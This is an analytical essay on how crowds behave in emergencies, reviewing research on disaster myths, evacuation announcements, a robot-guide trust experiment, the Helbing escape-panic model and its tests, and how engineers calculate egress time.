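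Tierney and colleagues argue that the order to pursue lawbreakers directly affected whether stranded people survived. That seems very likely, since an officer chasing looters cannot also be pulling people off roofs. But they call their analysis preliminary, and when they wrote it nobody had solid data on how much looting there had been. To count the deaths the order caused, we would need to know whom those officers would otherwise have reached.

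*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House Select Bipartisan Committee, drew on nine public hearings and more than 500,000 pages of documents. One failure it lists is that unsubstantiated rumours and uncritically repeated press reports, "at times fueled by top officials", delayed and disrupted the response. Members of Congress had no stake in the sociology of disasters, so this finding is independent support for part of the argument.

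Officials responding to Hurricane Katrina mainly feared looting and violence, although the case is often used to show the harm done by belief in panic. It shows that false beliefs about crowds can distort a disaster response, but it provides little evidence about what officials do when they expect people to stampede.

Expecting some looting was not unreasonable either. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, there was large-scale looting on the Caribbean island of St Croix, though not in the other places Hugo damaged. Quarantelli attributed it to the destruction of most of the island's buildings, the near-collapse of its government, victims' uncertainty about when help would come, and existing high crime and deep inequality. Tierney and colleagues think New Orleans after Katrina was similar in many ways. Officials can't quickly fix inequality, but they can reduce uncertainty about help by telling people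 when buses will arrive.

Residents act on disaster myths too. Some ignore evacuation orders and stay home to protect their property from looting that will probably not happen, which exposes them to the storm.

### What "elite panic" claims

Some researchers say that the people in charge are the ones who panic. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that elites fear panic, cause it, and panic themselves. Their examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and they describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive". Others use the term "elite panic" differently. In *Elite Panic*, Schneier quotes an interview in which the writer Rebecca Solnit says that elites tend to see human nature as selfish and "essentially monstrous". Alkalai Tavori and colleagues use the term for the fear that public panic will do more harm than the disaster.

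The claim that elites fear panic is the easiest to support, because officials sometimes say they do, as they did after Fukushima. Showing that elites cause panic would require a case in which people in a crowd abandoned each other because of what officials had done. A late warning might well have that effect in a crowded room. The delayed warning at the Beverly Hills Supper Club is not such a case, because there is no evidence that anyone there kept quiet for fear of panic, and most people stayed orderly.

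The claim that elites panic is the weakest, because it uses "panic" loosely, which disaster researchers rightly criticise others for doing. A governor who sends soldiers after looters may be frightened, misinformed or anxious to look in control, but is not fleeing. It would be clearer to say what the governor believed and ordered.

The phrase does draw attention to planners' seldom-questioned assumption that the authorities and emergency services are less prone to panic than the crowd. All five groups in the British survey agreed with this assumption, with average scores from 4.49 to 5.25. Most research on panic has studied the people trying to escape, so there is much less evidence about the people giving the orders.

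### Five evacuations of one station

The effect of messages on crowds is easier to test, because a researcher can change an announcement and time the response. In *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, Proulx and Sime (1991) describe a study for the transport authority in Newcastle, England. They evacuated its most complex underground station five times and gave passengers different information each time.

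| What passengers heard or saw | Approximate time to clear the station |
|---|---|
| Alarm bell only | 15 minutes |
| Bell and two members of staff | 8 minutes |
| Bell and minimal announcements without directions | 10½ minutes |
| Bell, two members of staff and announcements with directions | 7 minutes |
| Bell and improved announcements with directions | 6 minutes |

When only the alarm bell rang in the station, passengers took more than eight minutes to start leaving. With improved announcements, they started within about a minute and a half. If smoke had made the station unsurvivable after nine minutes, whether everyone got out in time would have depended on which warning they heard.

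The minimal announcements, which told passengers that something was wrong but not where to go, worked less well than two members of staff. Announcements with directions worked better, and the improved version cleared the station fastest, with no staff there to help. Proulx and Sime recommend telling people promptly what is happening, what to do and why. Both evacuations that used directions were quick and safe, which is evidence against the idea that people need protecting from the truth.

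Each condition ran only once, with different passengers each time, so the one-minute difference between the two best results could easily be chance. The gap between six minutes and fifteen is much harder to explain by chance. Although the trial cannot show how people would respond to the same announcement with smoke in the tunnel and one exit blocked, it does show that a bell is a poor warning, probably because most people who hear one have heard many false alarms. Scientific American likewise reports that live announcements give people credible information about a danger more effectively than sirens do.

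Research suggests that wording matters in real emergencies too. Mallett, Vaught and Brnich (1993), in *Sociotechnical communication in an underground mine fire*, interviewed coal miners who had escaped a major fire and identified points where the miners' interpretation of the warnings became a problem. They concluded that a few fairly simple changes could have made the warnings more effective. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, reviewed research relevant to nuclear accidents and found that whether people protect themselves depends on a warning's content and how it reaches them.

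### Showers in a car park

After a chemical attack, responders need people to stay where they are, undress and shower, although many would rather go home. There are usually too few responders to force people to do this, so they have to rely on willing compliance. *Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes* (Carter, Drury and colleagues, 2014) tested three ways of communicating with 111 students in a car park at the University of Sussex. Nine firefighters took part. The students waited for 20 minutes, stripped to their swimwear and went through a real decontamination unit in groups of about ten.

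The 37 students in the "brief" condition received only basic instructions. The 32 in the "standard practice" condition received full practical instructions but no explanation. The other 42 also heard why the shower mattered for their health and what the firefighters were doing. The firefighters were told to be as helpful as possible to this group.

| | Brief | Standard practice | Full explanation |
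|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in the unit | 11 min 50 s | 14 min 50 s | 10 min 48 s |
| Gap between fastest and slowest group | 11 min 18 s | 6 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| Students who reported confusion | 24% | 38% | 12% |
| Students nervous because responders said too little | 21% | 38% | 0% |

The ideal time was 9 minutes 30 seconds. One group in the brief condition finished in 8 minutes 30 seconds and may not have washed properly, while another took almost 20 minutes. That unpredictability is at least as serious as the slower average for someone planning how many people a unit can handle. Observers also saw significantly more disobedience in the brief condition than in either of the others.

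The conditions ran in a fixed order, with the brief condition first and the full explanation last, so the firefighters may have improved with practice. Practice alone can't explain the times, because the second condition was the slowest. But practice could explain some of the fall in visible confusion, which was most common in the first condition and least common in the last. Each condition had only four or five groups, and Carter and colleagues did not test whether the differences in time were statistically significant.

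The experiment does not show whether practical instructions, explanation or friendliness matters most, because the students who did best received more of all three. In the standard condition, the firefighters were unsure how much they could say and said less than planned, and students rated the practical information no higher than students in the brief condition did. A fire service could still reasonably adopt all three together.

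Carter and colleagues think explanation works by making responders seem legitimate, so that people identify with them and cooperate. Students who heard the full explanation rated the responders' legitimacy at 6.41 out of 7, compared with 5.01 and 4.85 in the other two groups. But the statistical model explained only 3% of the variation in how willing students were to comply in a real incident, and its last step, from a sense of acting together to compliance, was not significant. The evidence that the communication helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for this account of why it helped.

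Students helped each other slightly more often in the brief condition, perhaps because the firefighters were doing less for them, but the difference was not significant. Carter and colleagues add that people who trust each other but distrust the responders might help one another to leave. Shared social identity, which helped survivors of the London bombings, could then contribute to spreading the contamination.

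*Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* (Carter, Amlôt and colleagues, 2016), a later summary of this research, suggests that withholding information for fear of panic may create the disorder authorities hope to prevent. The car park experiment supports the weaker claim that people who are told less are more confused and less compliant. It did not test panic, because everyone knew the chemical was imaginary. The researchers also decided in advance what the firefighters would say, so the experiment did not test what officials would choose to tell people.

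Researchers could better test the whole argument by showing the evidence on panic to half the staff in a set of control rooms. They would then run an unannounced drill in every building and record what the staff said, when they said it and how long people took to leave. If expecting panic does harm, the trained staff should give earlier and fuller warnings, and their buildings should empty faster. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues found no study of whether such training changes decisions during disasters.

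### Following a robot

People may trust a machine's instructions too much. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published an experiment in which a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. While the participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the participant had come in through.

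All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it go wrong. With only 13 people in that group, the true rate among those who have seen such a robot fail could be as low as about 79%, which would still be very high. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants did not leave by the way they had entered.

Some of this trust was reasonable. A person who sees smoke and a robot labelled for emergencies might well suppose that it is guided by information they lack. A robot that failed to find a meeting room might still be able to find an exit. Participants also knew they were in a university study, where people tend to use equipment the way it seems meant to be used. In the team's earlier experiments on a computer screen, people had been more willing to abandon a robot after it made a mistake, which is another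 reason to be careful with surveys about imaginary emergencies.

A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and the Newcastle announcements and the firefighters' messages also came from people who knew the situation. None of these trials tested a system that composes its own instructions as a fire develops. Such a system could give fluent, specific instructions that are wrong. The Newcastle announcements were effective because they gave clear directions and a reason for them, and those features would make a mistaken announcement effective too.

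Passengers in Newcastle were slow to act on a bell, but participants in Georgia readily followed a robot they had seen fail, so it would be unsafe to assume that people who ignore alarms will also ignore a machine's bad advice. A trial of an automated guide should include some wrong directions, in a building where following them is harmless, and count how many people obey. A safety proof for the guide would need those figures for each message it can send, because its announcements change how the people in the world model behave.

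## The escape-panic model and the tests of its predictions

An automated guide also needs a model of how people move once they have decided to go. Many simulations still rely on equations from *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (2000), in which the physicists Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek treated a crowd as particles that propel themselves and push on each other. Nearly 3,000 later publications cite it, according to Haghani and Ronchi (2023), in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*. The 2000 paper made two well-known predictions, that a crowd in a great hurry takes longer to get out and that panicking people follow each other and leave other exits unused.

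### Forces between bodies

Each simulated person has a mass *m*, a velocity **v**, a desired speed *v*₀ and a desired direction **e**. The person accelerates according to

*m* d**v**/d*t* = *m*(*v*₀**e** − **v**)/*τ* + forces from other people + forces from walls.

The first term on the right drives people towards the velocity they want, and the reaction time *τ* sets how quickly they get there. Helbing and colleagues chose a mass of 80 kg, for an average football fan, and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. For someone who is standing still and wants to walk at 1 m/s, the driving force is 80 × 1/0.5, or 160 newtons. If the same person wants to run at 5 m/s, it is 800 newtons. The force is the same whether the person is late for a train or escaping a fire, as long as the desired speed is the same.

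Other people exert force on a person in three ways. Two people touch when *d*, the distance between their centres, is less than *r*, the sum of their radii.

- Repulsion, *A* exp[(*r* − *d*)/*B*], represents the wish to keep a distance. With *A* = 2,000 newtons and *B* = 8 cm, it is about 4 newtons across a gap of half a metre and 2,000 newtons when the bodies touch.
- Compression, *k*(*r* − *d*), acts only between people who are touching. An overlap of one centimetre produces 1,200 newtons.
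- Friction, *κ*(*r* − *d*)Δ*v*, slows people who are touching and sliding past each other at a relative speed Δ*v*. With an overlap of one centimetre and a sliding speed of 0.5 m/s, it also comes to 1,200 newtons.

Walls exert the same three forces. Because people pass their push on to whoever is in front, the forces add up. In a single-file queue against a closed door, two neighbours touch only when the people behind push with a combined force of more than 2,000 newtons. That takes 13 people who want to walk at 1 m/s, but only three who want to run at 5 m/s. People in the model count as injured and become obstacles when the forces squeezing them exceed 1,600 newtons per metre of their circumference, which is about 3,000 newtons in total for a person 60 cm across. This part of the model fits what happened outside The Who's concert in Cincinnati, where many modest pushes combined into a lethal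 force.

### Why hurrying can slow a crowd down

Friction explains how a crowd can lose time by hurrying. Suppose that someone is trying to slip past a neighbour who is standing still, while the combined push of ten people presses the two together. (This is a simplified calculation from the model's equations, with the repulsion held at 2,000 newtons once the bodies touch.) If *F* is the driving force of one person, the bodies overlap by *δ* = (10*F* − 2,000)/*k* metres, or not at all if ten people push with less than 2,000 newtons. The person slides at the speed where driving force and friction balance, which is

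*u* = *v*₀/(1 + 1,500*δ*).

At a desired speed of 1.2 m/s, ten people push with 1,920 newtons. The bodies do not touch, and the person gets past at 1.2 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, the bodies overlap by about 3 mm and the person slides past at only 0.25 m/s. At 5 m/s, the overlap is 5 cm and the speed falls to 0.07 m/s. With only two people pressing, the bodies would not touch even at 5 m/s. The slowdown therefore depends on how many people push toward the same spot, which is why it weakens at wider exits.

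Helbing and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 200 people leaving a room 15 metres square through a door one metre wide. Up to a desired speed of about 1.5 m/s, hurrying emptied the room sooner. Above that speed, hurrying made the evacuation take longer, which is known as the faster-is-slower effect. People formed arches across the door and came out in bursts whenever an arch broke.

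They also described how a delay, such as a queue, could start the trouble even without a fire. A person's impatience is *p* = 1 − (average speed towards the exit)/(desired speed), and as *p* increases, the desired speed rises towards a maximum. If someone who wanted to walk at 1 m/s manages only half that, *p* is 0.5. With a maximum of 5 m/s, the new desired speed is 3 m/s, and the person pushes three times as hard. This can slow the flow through the door further and make everyone more impatient.

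### Following others through smoke

In another simulation, 90 people had to escape from a smoky room of the same size. It had two doors, which people could find only by coming within two metres of them. Each person's desired direction was

**e** = N[(1 − *p*) × own direction + *p* × average direction of the neighbours],

where N rescales the result to length one and the neighbours are the people within a certain radius, such as five metres. Helbing and colleagues call *p* the panic parameter. A high *p* produces herding, which means copying the direction of the people nearby. If someone wants to go north while all the neighbours are heading east, the person goes north-east when *p* is 0.5 and almost due east when *p* is 0.8.

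More people escaped within 30 seconds at an intermediate value of *p* than at either extreme. To see why, suppose that anyone who searches has a 10% chance of finding a door in time. If everyone searches alone, 10% of them get out. If the whole crowd moves together, there is a 10% chance that everyone gets out and a 90% chance that nobody does. But if ten people search separately and the rest follow whoever succeeds, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that somebody finds a door, and the others may then get out too. This calculation is too optimistic for the simulated room, where people copy the average direction of their neighbours and can't tell which of them has found a door.

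The model uses *p* for both impatience and imitation, and Helbing and colleagues conclude that changing *p* alone is enough to switch the model from normal conditions to panic. Impatience and imitation need separate parameters and separate evidence, because either can occur without the other. A woman who runs back for her son is in a great hurry and copies nobody, while people in a calm queue copy each other all the time.

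### What the model was based on

Helbing and colleagues acknowledged that they could not find suitable data on escape panics to test their model quantitatively. They chose *A* and *B* to match the distances people keep in normal walking and the ordinary flow through a door, which they took to be 0.73 people per second for an effective width of one metre. They nevertheless concluded that the model could be used to test whether buildings are suitable for emergencies. In a later review, *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, Helbing cautioned that models of everyday pedestrian streams are not very suitable for emergencies unless modellers at least change the parameters. Choosing the new values requires data from emergencies.

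The data on ordinary walking are uncertain too. Schadschneider, Klingsch and colleagues (2008), in *Evacuation Dynamics*, compared planning guidelines with measurements and found that the maximum flow ranged from 1.2 to 1.8 people per second for each metre of width, and the density at which a crowd stops moving from 3.8 to 10 people per square metre.

A more basic problem, which Haghani and Ronchi point out, is that Helbing and colleagues cited John Keating's article "The myth of panic" to support their statement that fires sometimes trigger panic. They cited Johnson's study of the Cincinnati concert as evidence of stampedes in a rush for seats, but that study found no stampede. An editorial in the same issue of *Nature* also cited Johnson's study as evidence that crowds panic.

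Haghani and Ronchi make a similar complaint about Helbing and colleagues' use of a 1957 article by Quarantelli, but this one is less well supported. They had trouble tracing the article and judged it by what Quarantelli wrote in 2001, by which time his views had changed. In 1954 he still treated panic flight as real, so the 1957 article may well support some of what Helbing and colleagues took from it.

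Haghani and Ronchi also examined the supposed signs of escape panic. Arches form at narrow doors in laboratory experiments, where nobody is in danger, and a queue builds up wherever people arrive faster than they can get through. Neither is a sign of panic, nor is moving fast. But Haghani and Ronchi overstate their case when they write that the evidence does not support competitive behaviour in life-threatening situations. People shoved at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, and some survivors of the Station fire said the crowd had pushed them. Such behaviour is uncommon in emergencies overall, but it does happen at jammed doors, which the model was built to simulate.

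### Do people follow the crowd?

If danger makes people copy each other, they should crowd into one exit and neglect the rest, and should do so more as urgency increases. In a controlled experiment by Haghani and Sarvi, which Aguirre describes, people instead tended to avoid the exit that most others were heading for. Aguirre reports that urgency made no difference, while a 2019 review of the crowd literature reports that it made people even less likely to follow the majority. Neither result fits a panic parameter that rises with urgency.

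The 2019 review covered 24 empirical studies of herding, and the results depended on what people were deciding and how much they knew. In virtual buildings with few people, participants tended to choose the exit that others used, but in crowded ones they mostly avoided it, presumably because a busy exit means a longer wait. When they were less sure about their options, they gave more weight to what the majority did. People also copied minorities. Once one person left a queue to try another exit, others soon switched too.

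Some of the apparent support for herding came from experiments with ants. When researchers used a repellent to drive ants out of a chamber with two identical exits, most of the ants left through the same exit. The researchers suggested that panicking humans might behave similarly, but experiments with people have generally not reproduced this uneven use of exits.

People seem to copy each other in deciding when to move. In virtual-reality experiments, participants were slower to leave when the simulated people around them stayed put. Philpot and Levine's study of the carriage at Tower Hill found that passengers were more likely to run if those right beside them were running, while their distance from the explosion made no detectable difference. *A Cognition-Emotion-Personality Framework for Modeling Human-Like Awareness and Behavior in Emergency Evacuations* (Lygizou, Zervas and colleagues,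 2026) highlights this finding. The result is evidence of social influence in a real emergency, but neighbours also see and hear much the same things, so some of the clustering would have occurred without copying.

Crowding can also look like herding. Aguirre describes a 2016 experiment in which stressed participants followed their neighbours more often because the denser crowd gave them more neighbours to follow. Their individual tendency to imitate had not changed. Similarly, if 300 people all head for the door they came in by, they will look like a herd on video even if each of them chose it independently.

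These findings are good evidence against herding as a general response to danger. They are weaker evidence against the smoky-room simulation, because the simulated people do not know where the doors are, and uncertain people do tend to follow others. The simulation's weakness is that its occupants do not remember even how they came in. Visitors to a nightclub usually remember the entrance, and at the Station many of them headed for it.

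### Pushing through narrow doors

The faster-is-slower effect became well known before anyone had properly tested it. *Experimental evidence of the faster is slower effect* (Garcimartín et al., 2014) notes that much of the knowledge about it came from simulations, along with anecdotal evidence from recordings of disasters. Modellers even used the effect to check whether new simulations were realistic (Pastor, Garcimartín et al., 2015, *Experimental proof of Faster-is-Slower in multi-particle systems flowing through bottlenecks*), so a new simulation could pass as realistic by agreeing with an older one.

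Pastor and colleagues had about 95 volunteers leave a room as quickly as possible through a door 69 cm wide. Depending on the run, the volunteers had to avoid all contact, could touch each other lightly, or could push softly. The average time between one person coming out and the next increased as the rules allowed more contact. *Two dimensional outflows for cellular automata with shuffle updates* (2015) reports that the delay in such experiments with people is typically 15 to 20%.

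The average gap changed only a little, but long blockages became much more common. Pastor and colleagues fitted the longest gaps with a power law, in which the chance of a gap falls by a fixed factor each time its length doubles. They estimated that this factor was about six times smaller when people could push than when they had to avoid contact. An engineer who looked only at the average would underestimate how often the door might stay blocked dangerously long.

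Sheep rushing through a barn door for food and glass beads flowing out of a vibrating hopper showed the same effect. The beads also helped explain it. On a steeper slope, they flowed faster between clogs, but the arches they formed took longer to break. Beads have no fear or selfishness, so the effect does not depend on either.

The experiment supports the model's general idea better than its numbers. In the simulation, hurrying became counterproductive above 1.5 m/s. The volunteers approached the door at average top speeds of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.72 m/s, so the slowdown appeared well below the predicted threshold. Their door was narrower than the simulated one, which may account for some of the difference. Every group was also told to be quick, and the rules varied how much contact people allowed themselves, so it is hard to say what "desired speed" each group had.

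Other experiments contradict the effect. *Influence of selfish and polite behaviours on a pedestrian evacuation* (2016) describes one in which the experimenters varied the share of people told to behave selfishly. The door was 72 cm wide, only 3 cm wider than Pastor's, and the room emptied faster when more people were selfish. The paper's explanation is that Pastor's volunteers competed harder and put more pressure on each other.

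In *When ‘push’ does not come to ‘shove’*, Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini (2019) tested several exit widths because the evidence was mixed. Without aggressive pushing, a crowd in more of a hurry got out faster at every width. According to the paper's highlights, this holds only as long as pushing does not turn into forceful shoving.

Taking both door width and force into account reconciles most of these results. *When slower is faster* (2015) describes an aircraft study in which competition slowed people at doors narrower than a critical width and sped them up at wider ones. *A well-motivated model of pedestrian dynamics* (Üsten, Sieben and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments and concludes that flow falls only when the opening is narrower than about 80 cm and people are very highly motivated. *Body and mind* (2022) reports a newer simulation that fits this pattern, in which flow through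 a 60 cm door drops once the desired speed exceeds 1.7 m/s.

Helbing and colleagues predicted the effect in simulations of a door one metre wide, so if the 80 cm limit is right, experiments have not confirmed it at that width. It might still occur there if people shoved as hard as they could, which no ethical experiment can allow. Simulations of such extreme pushing also give conflicting results. In *From “faster is slower” to “faster is faster”*, Frank, Sticco and colleagues found that very high pressure changed what happened at the blockage, so that pushing harder sped up the evacuation again.

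If a guide tells people to slow down at a wide exit, they could lose time they need. But going through a door can be dangerous even when the room empties quickly. In the experiment by Haghani, Sarvi and Shahhoseini, density reached nine people per square metre at the highest level of competition, above the seven at which Fruin thought individuals lose control of their movement. A guide should consider the pressure in front of the door as well as the number of people coming out.

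Helbing and colleagues also proposed placing columns off-centre in front of exits to relieve the pressure. Haghani and Ronchi report that experiments have both confirmed and contradicted this, so it is not yet a safe basis for building design.

### Do the equations need panic?

Aguirre reports that in 2020 a researcher named Wang defended the model by arguing that its mathematics doesn't depend on the word "panic". On Wang's reading, the equations describe how a person moves under time pressure, and "stress" is a better name for what drives the motion. Schadschneider and colleagues, mainly physicists and engineers, also advise against the word "panic". They add that competing for an exit isn't irrational when everyone else is competing, which was the lesson of Mintz's bottle experiment.

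The defence works well for the forces between bodies, which include no term for fear or for concern about others. A father rushing his daughter to the door has a high desired speed, and his push adds to the pressure just as anyone else's would. The equations can therefore describe a crowd crush even if mass panic never happens.

The defence works less well for the panic parameter, because the idea that people copy each other more as they panic is a psychological claim, and the experiments on exit choice mostly count against it. Wang kept a version of this claim, suggesting that time pressure weakens people's reasoning and makes them more likely to follow others, but Aguirre rightly doubts this. The basic model also leaves out ties between particular people. It has no force drawing a husband at the bar towards his wife near the stage, so he walks to the exit unless the modeller gives him another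 destination.

Haghani and Ronchi also object that desired speed has no clear meaning for someone stuck in a crowd. An observer can measure how fast people walk along an empty corridor, but not how fast someone wedged in a doorway would like to go. They suggest that ordinary crowds may never reach the point where, in the model, more effort stops getting people out sooner and starts to slow them down. The experiments at wider doors are consistent with this, but Pastor's experiment is not.

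Üsten and colleagues replace the fixed desired speed with a motivation that changes from moment to moment, depending on how much people value reaching the front, how close they are to it, and where they are relative to others. This fits experiments in which people imagined queuing for a concert. Observers rated each person from "falling behind" to "strong pushing", and few people stayed in one category, even though all had received the same instructions. People generally pushed harder as they got closer to the entrance.

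The newer model therefore makes a different prediction about delay. In the 2000 model, anyone who is held up becomes more impatient and pushes harder, whereas in the newer one, someone whom others keep overtaking may decide that the front is out of reach and stop trying. This prediction fits the older observation that trapped miners and submarine crews tend not to panic when they see no way out. But Üsten and colleagues tested their model on crowds waiting for a concert and leave evacuations through an open door to future work. They also stress that strong motivation need not make people competitive, since people who badly want to get out may do best by cooperating.

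### How researchers use the word

Disagreement about the model falls partly along disciplinary lines. The same 2019 review screened nearly 200 articles for statements about panic, irrationality and herding, and extracted about 112 comments on panic. The most common comment, found 27 times, was that the theory of panic lacks empirical support, and most of these came from social science. The claim that panic itself causes injuries or makes them worse appeared 13 times, mostly in modelling studies in the physical sciences. Another 12 comments were complaints that panic has no agreed definition.

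Overall, the statements for and against mass panic were roughly balanced. Most of the physical scientists treated panic as an established fact, while most of the social scientists disputed it. In the review's quotations, no physical scientist mentioned panic before 2000, when Helbing and colleagues published their model. These counts measure opinion rather than the amount of evidence, because 27 comments can repeat the findings of a handful of studies. The reviewers also admitted that their selection and sorting of the quotations was partly subjective.

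The two camps overlap somewhat. Critics of "irrationality" were about equally common in the social and physical sciences, and Schadschneider and colleagues rejected "panic" from within physics and engineering. In March 2021 Aguirre searched a database for publications on computer simulation of building evacuations and found 1,580. Of these, 401 mentioned panic, though some may have done so to reject it. Aguirre estimates that probably fewer than 20% of such studies still assume that panic is irrational.

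The disagreement persists partly because "panic" has incompatible meanings. Some modellers represent it as random movement and others as following the crowd, but people who reliably follow a crowd are not moving at random. The 2019 review recommended dropping all three terms and asking narrower questions, such as how urgency affects the choice of exit. The experiments on exits and doors show that this approach works, since they produced usable results without anyone deciding whether the participants had panicked.

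### Panic contagion in recent models

Modellers were still including contagious panic in their simulations in 2026. Buxton (2026), in *A Social Force Model of the Evacuation from a Big Box Store*, gives each shopper a panic level between 0 and 1. It rises when more panicked people are nearby or when the shopper is moving at less than 75% of the desired speed, and otherwise gradually falls. A neighbour's influence weakens with the square of the distance, so a panicked person one metre away has 25 times the influence of one five metres away. Panicked shoppers want to move faster and are more likely to switch to the exit their neighbours are using, while calmer shoppers are more likely to notice a better exit and switch to it.

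In Buxton's simulations, panic mostly sped up evacuation. When panicked people could speed up more, the time to get out fell by roughly 30%. Restricting shoppers to the two main entrances, instead of all seven exits, added an average of 7.5 seconds. The simulated shoppers had an average panic level of 0.5 before anything had happened, and they set off after an average of 10 seconds. Neither figure comes from observing real shoppers. In the Newcastle station, passengers who heard only a bell took more than eight minutes to start leaving, and a delay like that would be far longer than the 7.5 seconds added by restricting the exits.

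In the framework built by Lygizou and colleagues, panic makes evacuation less efficient because frightened people forget exits, lose control of their movements, fall and trample each other. The two models give different answers about whether panic speeds people up or slows them down. This is largely because Buxton mainly made panicked people faster, while Lygizou and colleagues made frightened people less competent, and neither result is evidence of what panic does in a real building.

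Lygizou and colleagues acknowledge that extreme panic is relatively rare and that the concept is ambiguous, so they reserve the term for very high levels of fear. But their model makes such fear hard to contain because people adopt the highest fear level among their neighbours, a rule taken from ESCAPES, an earlier evacuation simulator. If 100 people can all influence each other and each independently has a 1% chance of becoming extremely afraid, there is a 63% chance that at least one does and that the fear then spreads to everyone else. Authority figures can reduce this fear and panicked people get a temporary cooldown, but calm neighbours have no such effect. McDougall, by contrast, thought in 1920 that a few conspicuously calm people could stop a panic from spreading.

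Their rule for spreading information has a similar imbalance. Each person has a level of certainty, from 0 to 1, that there is a fire, and leaves once it is high enough. Meeting a convinced eyewitness adds 0.2 to this certainty, while meeting someone who knows nothing subtracts 0.001, so it takes 200 uninformed people to cancel out one eyewitness. But in the virtual-reality experiments, people delayed because others stayed put, which suggests that passive bystanders have a much stronger influence than the rule gives them.

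Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, tried to avoid such rules by having a language model decide how each simulated person reacts. Each agent has a personality profile and a short memory, and receives descriptions of its neighbours' faces, gestures, movements and cries. About every three seconds, the language model updates the agent's emotions and chooses its next action, which can include helping someone. Although no equation transfers fear between agents, alarm spread outwards from the first frightened agents until the share of alarmed agents levelled off.

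This shows that contagion can arise in a simulation without anyone programming it in directly, but it is weak evidence about people. Language models learn from text that includes many fictional and journalistic accounts of panicking crowds, so the agents may be reproducing the disaster myth. The outcome also depended on which language model Durupinar used and on the personalities in the prompts. An ambiguous alarm set off panic only in some mixtures of personalities. The crowds were small and sparse, and Durupinar says the model still needs validation against data from human crowds.

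Footage of false alarms could provide that validation. Researchers could give the agents the sights and sounds available to people in a street or station, then compare how many agents and how many people in the footage ran, hid or asked a stranger what was happening. They would need an incident that occurred after the language model's training ended, because its training data might otherwise include accounts of how the crowd behaved.

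## Models built on delay, group ties and helping

Simulations derived from the escape-panic model mainly describe people who are already moving. Fire engineers also have to account for the time before people start moving, which often determines whether they get out.

### Available and required time

Engineers compare two times. The available safe egress time is how long a space stays survivable, and the required safe egress time is how long people need to leave it. A design passes if the available time is longer, with some margin for error in both estimates. The required time has four parts:

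- detection, until a sensor or a person notices the fire;
- alarm, until people in the building receive a warning;
- pre-movement, until they start to leave;
- travel, which covers walking to an exit and queueing to get through it.

Schadschneider and colleagues divide the same period into detection, awareness, decision, reaction and movement. In that scheme, "pre-movement time" can mean all four stages before movement, so an engineer who mixes the two schemes may count detection twice.

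An invented hall holds 600 people. Its exits let through 4 people a second, and smoke makes it deadly 360 seconds after detection. Once the crowd is moving, emptying the hall takes 600/4 = 150 seconds, if the walk to the doors is short. That leaves 210 seconds for the alarm to sound and people to start moving. If the alarm takes 30 seconds, people have three minutes to start moving. For every second that everyone waits beyond that, four more people are still inside when the smoke becomes deadly.

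Pushing matters much less here. In the experiments where it slowed people at a narrow door, the delay was typically 15 to 20%, which would add at most 30 seconds. Doubling the exit capacity would save 75 seconds. But the Newcastle passengers who heard only a bell took more than eight minutes to start leaving, and in this hall they would still have been in their places when the smoke arrived. With the improved announcements, which got people moving within about a minute and a half, the hall would be empty 90 seconds before the smoke arrived.

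### When start times are spread out

If everyone starts at the same moment, the evacuation takes the delay plus 150 seconds. Usually some people leave while others are still deciding, so part of the delay overlaps with the queueing. Let *n*(*t*) be the number of people who have not started moving just before time *t*. They cannot all be through the doors before *t* + *n*(*t*)/4, and the last person gets out at the maximum of this expression over all *t*.

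The table applies this to four patterns, with all times in seconds after detection.

| When people start | Average start + 150 | Latest start + 150 | Last person out | Still inside at 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60 | 210 | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| All at 300 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| Evenly from 60 to 300 | 330 | 450 | 300 | 0 |
| 540 evenly from 60 to 120, and 60 at 350 | 266 | 500 | 365 | 20 |

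In the third pattern nobody queues, because people reach the doors at 2.5 a second and the doors can pass 4 a second. An engineer who added 150 seconds to the latest start time would reject a plan that works. In the last pattern, an engineer who added 150 seconds to the average start time would expect everyone to get out with 94 seconds to spare, but 20 people are still inside when the smoke becomes deadly. Engineers therefore need the whole distribution of start times, especially the slowest tenth.

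### How long people wait

Good data on that distribution are scarce. The World Trade Center medians of three and five minutes come from survivors' memories, and a median does not show how long the slowest tenth took. Drills can supply accurate timings, but Schadschneider and colleagues point out that a drill does not convey the stress of a real evacuation.

Simulators often rely on default values. *A-Evac* (2017) describes one that takes its delays from a New Zealand verification method and a 2004 British standard. In the room where the fire starts, the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. Elsewhere it follows a log-normal distribution with parameters 3.04 and 0.142, which is skewed towards long delays. The list of defaults gives no unit for either delay. If 3.04 is the logarithm of a time in seconds, the median delay is 21 seconds, and the 600-person hall empties with more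 than two and a half minutes to spare. If 3.04 is an average in minutes, the hall empties about two seconds too late.

The narrow spread is a bigger problem than the missing unit. If the simulator draws each person's delay from this distribution, only about one person in a thousand takes more than 1.6 times the median on the first reading, and the spread is even narrower on the second. Real delays vary more. Even the two World Trade Center medians differ by a factor of about 1.7.

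For *Model Capacity Frontier*, Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026) more recently filmed the crowd leaving a university graduation ceremony in a football stadium in 2025 and 2026. About 12,300 people attended. There was no emergency in either year, and most people left their seats within about three minutes both times. The slowest distribution the researchers considered plausible is the positive half of a bell curve, in which 90% of people are moving after 300 seconds.

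If the people in the hall waited like that after an alarm at 30 seconds, the doors would never be overloaded, but about 42 of the 600 would still not have started to leave when the smoke became deadly. This assumes, too pessimistically, that nobody hurries on seeing smoke, but the example shows that people can die without crowding at the exits.

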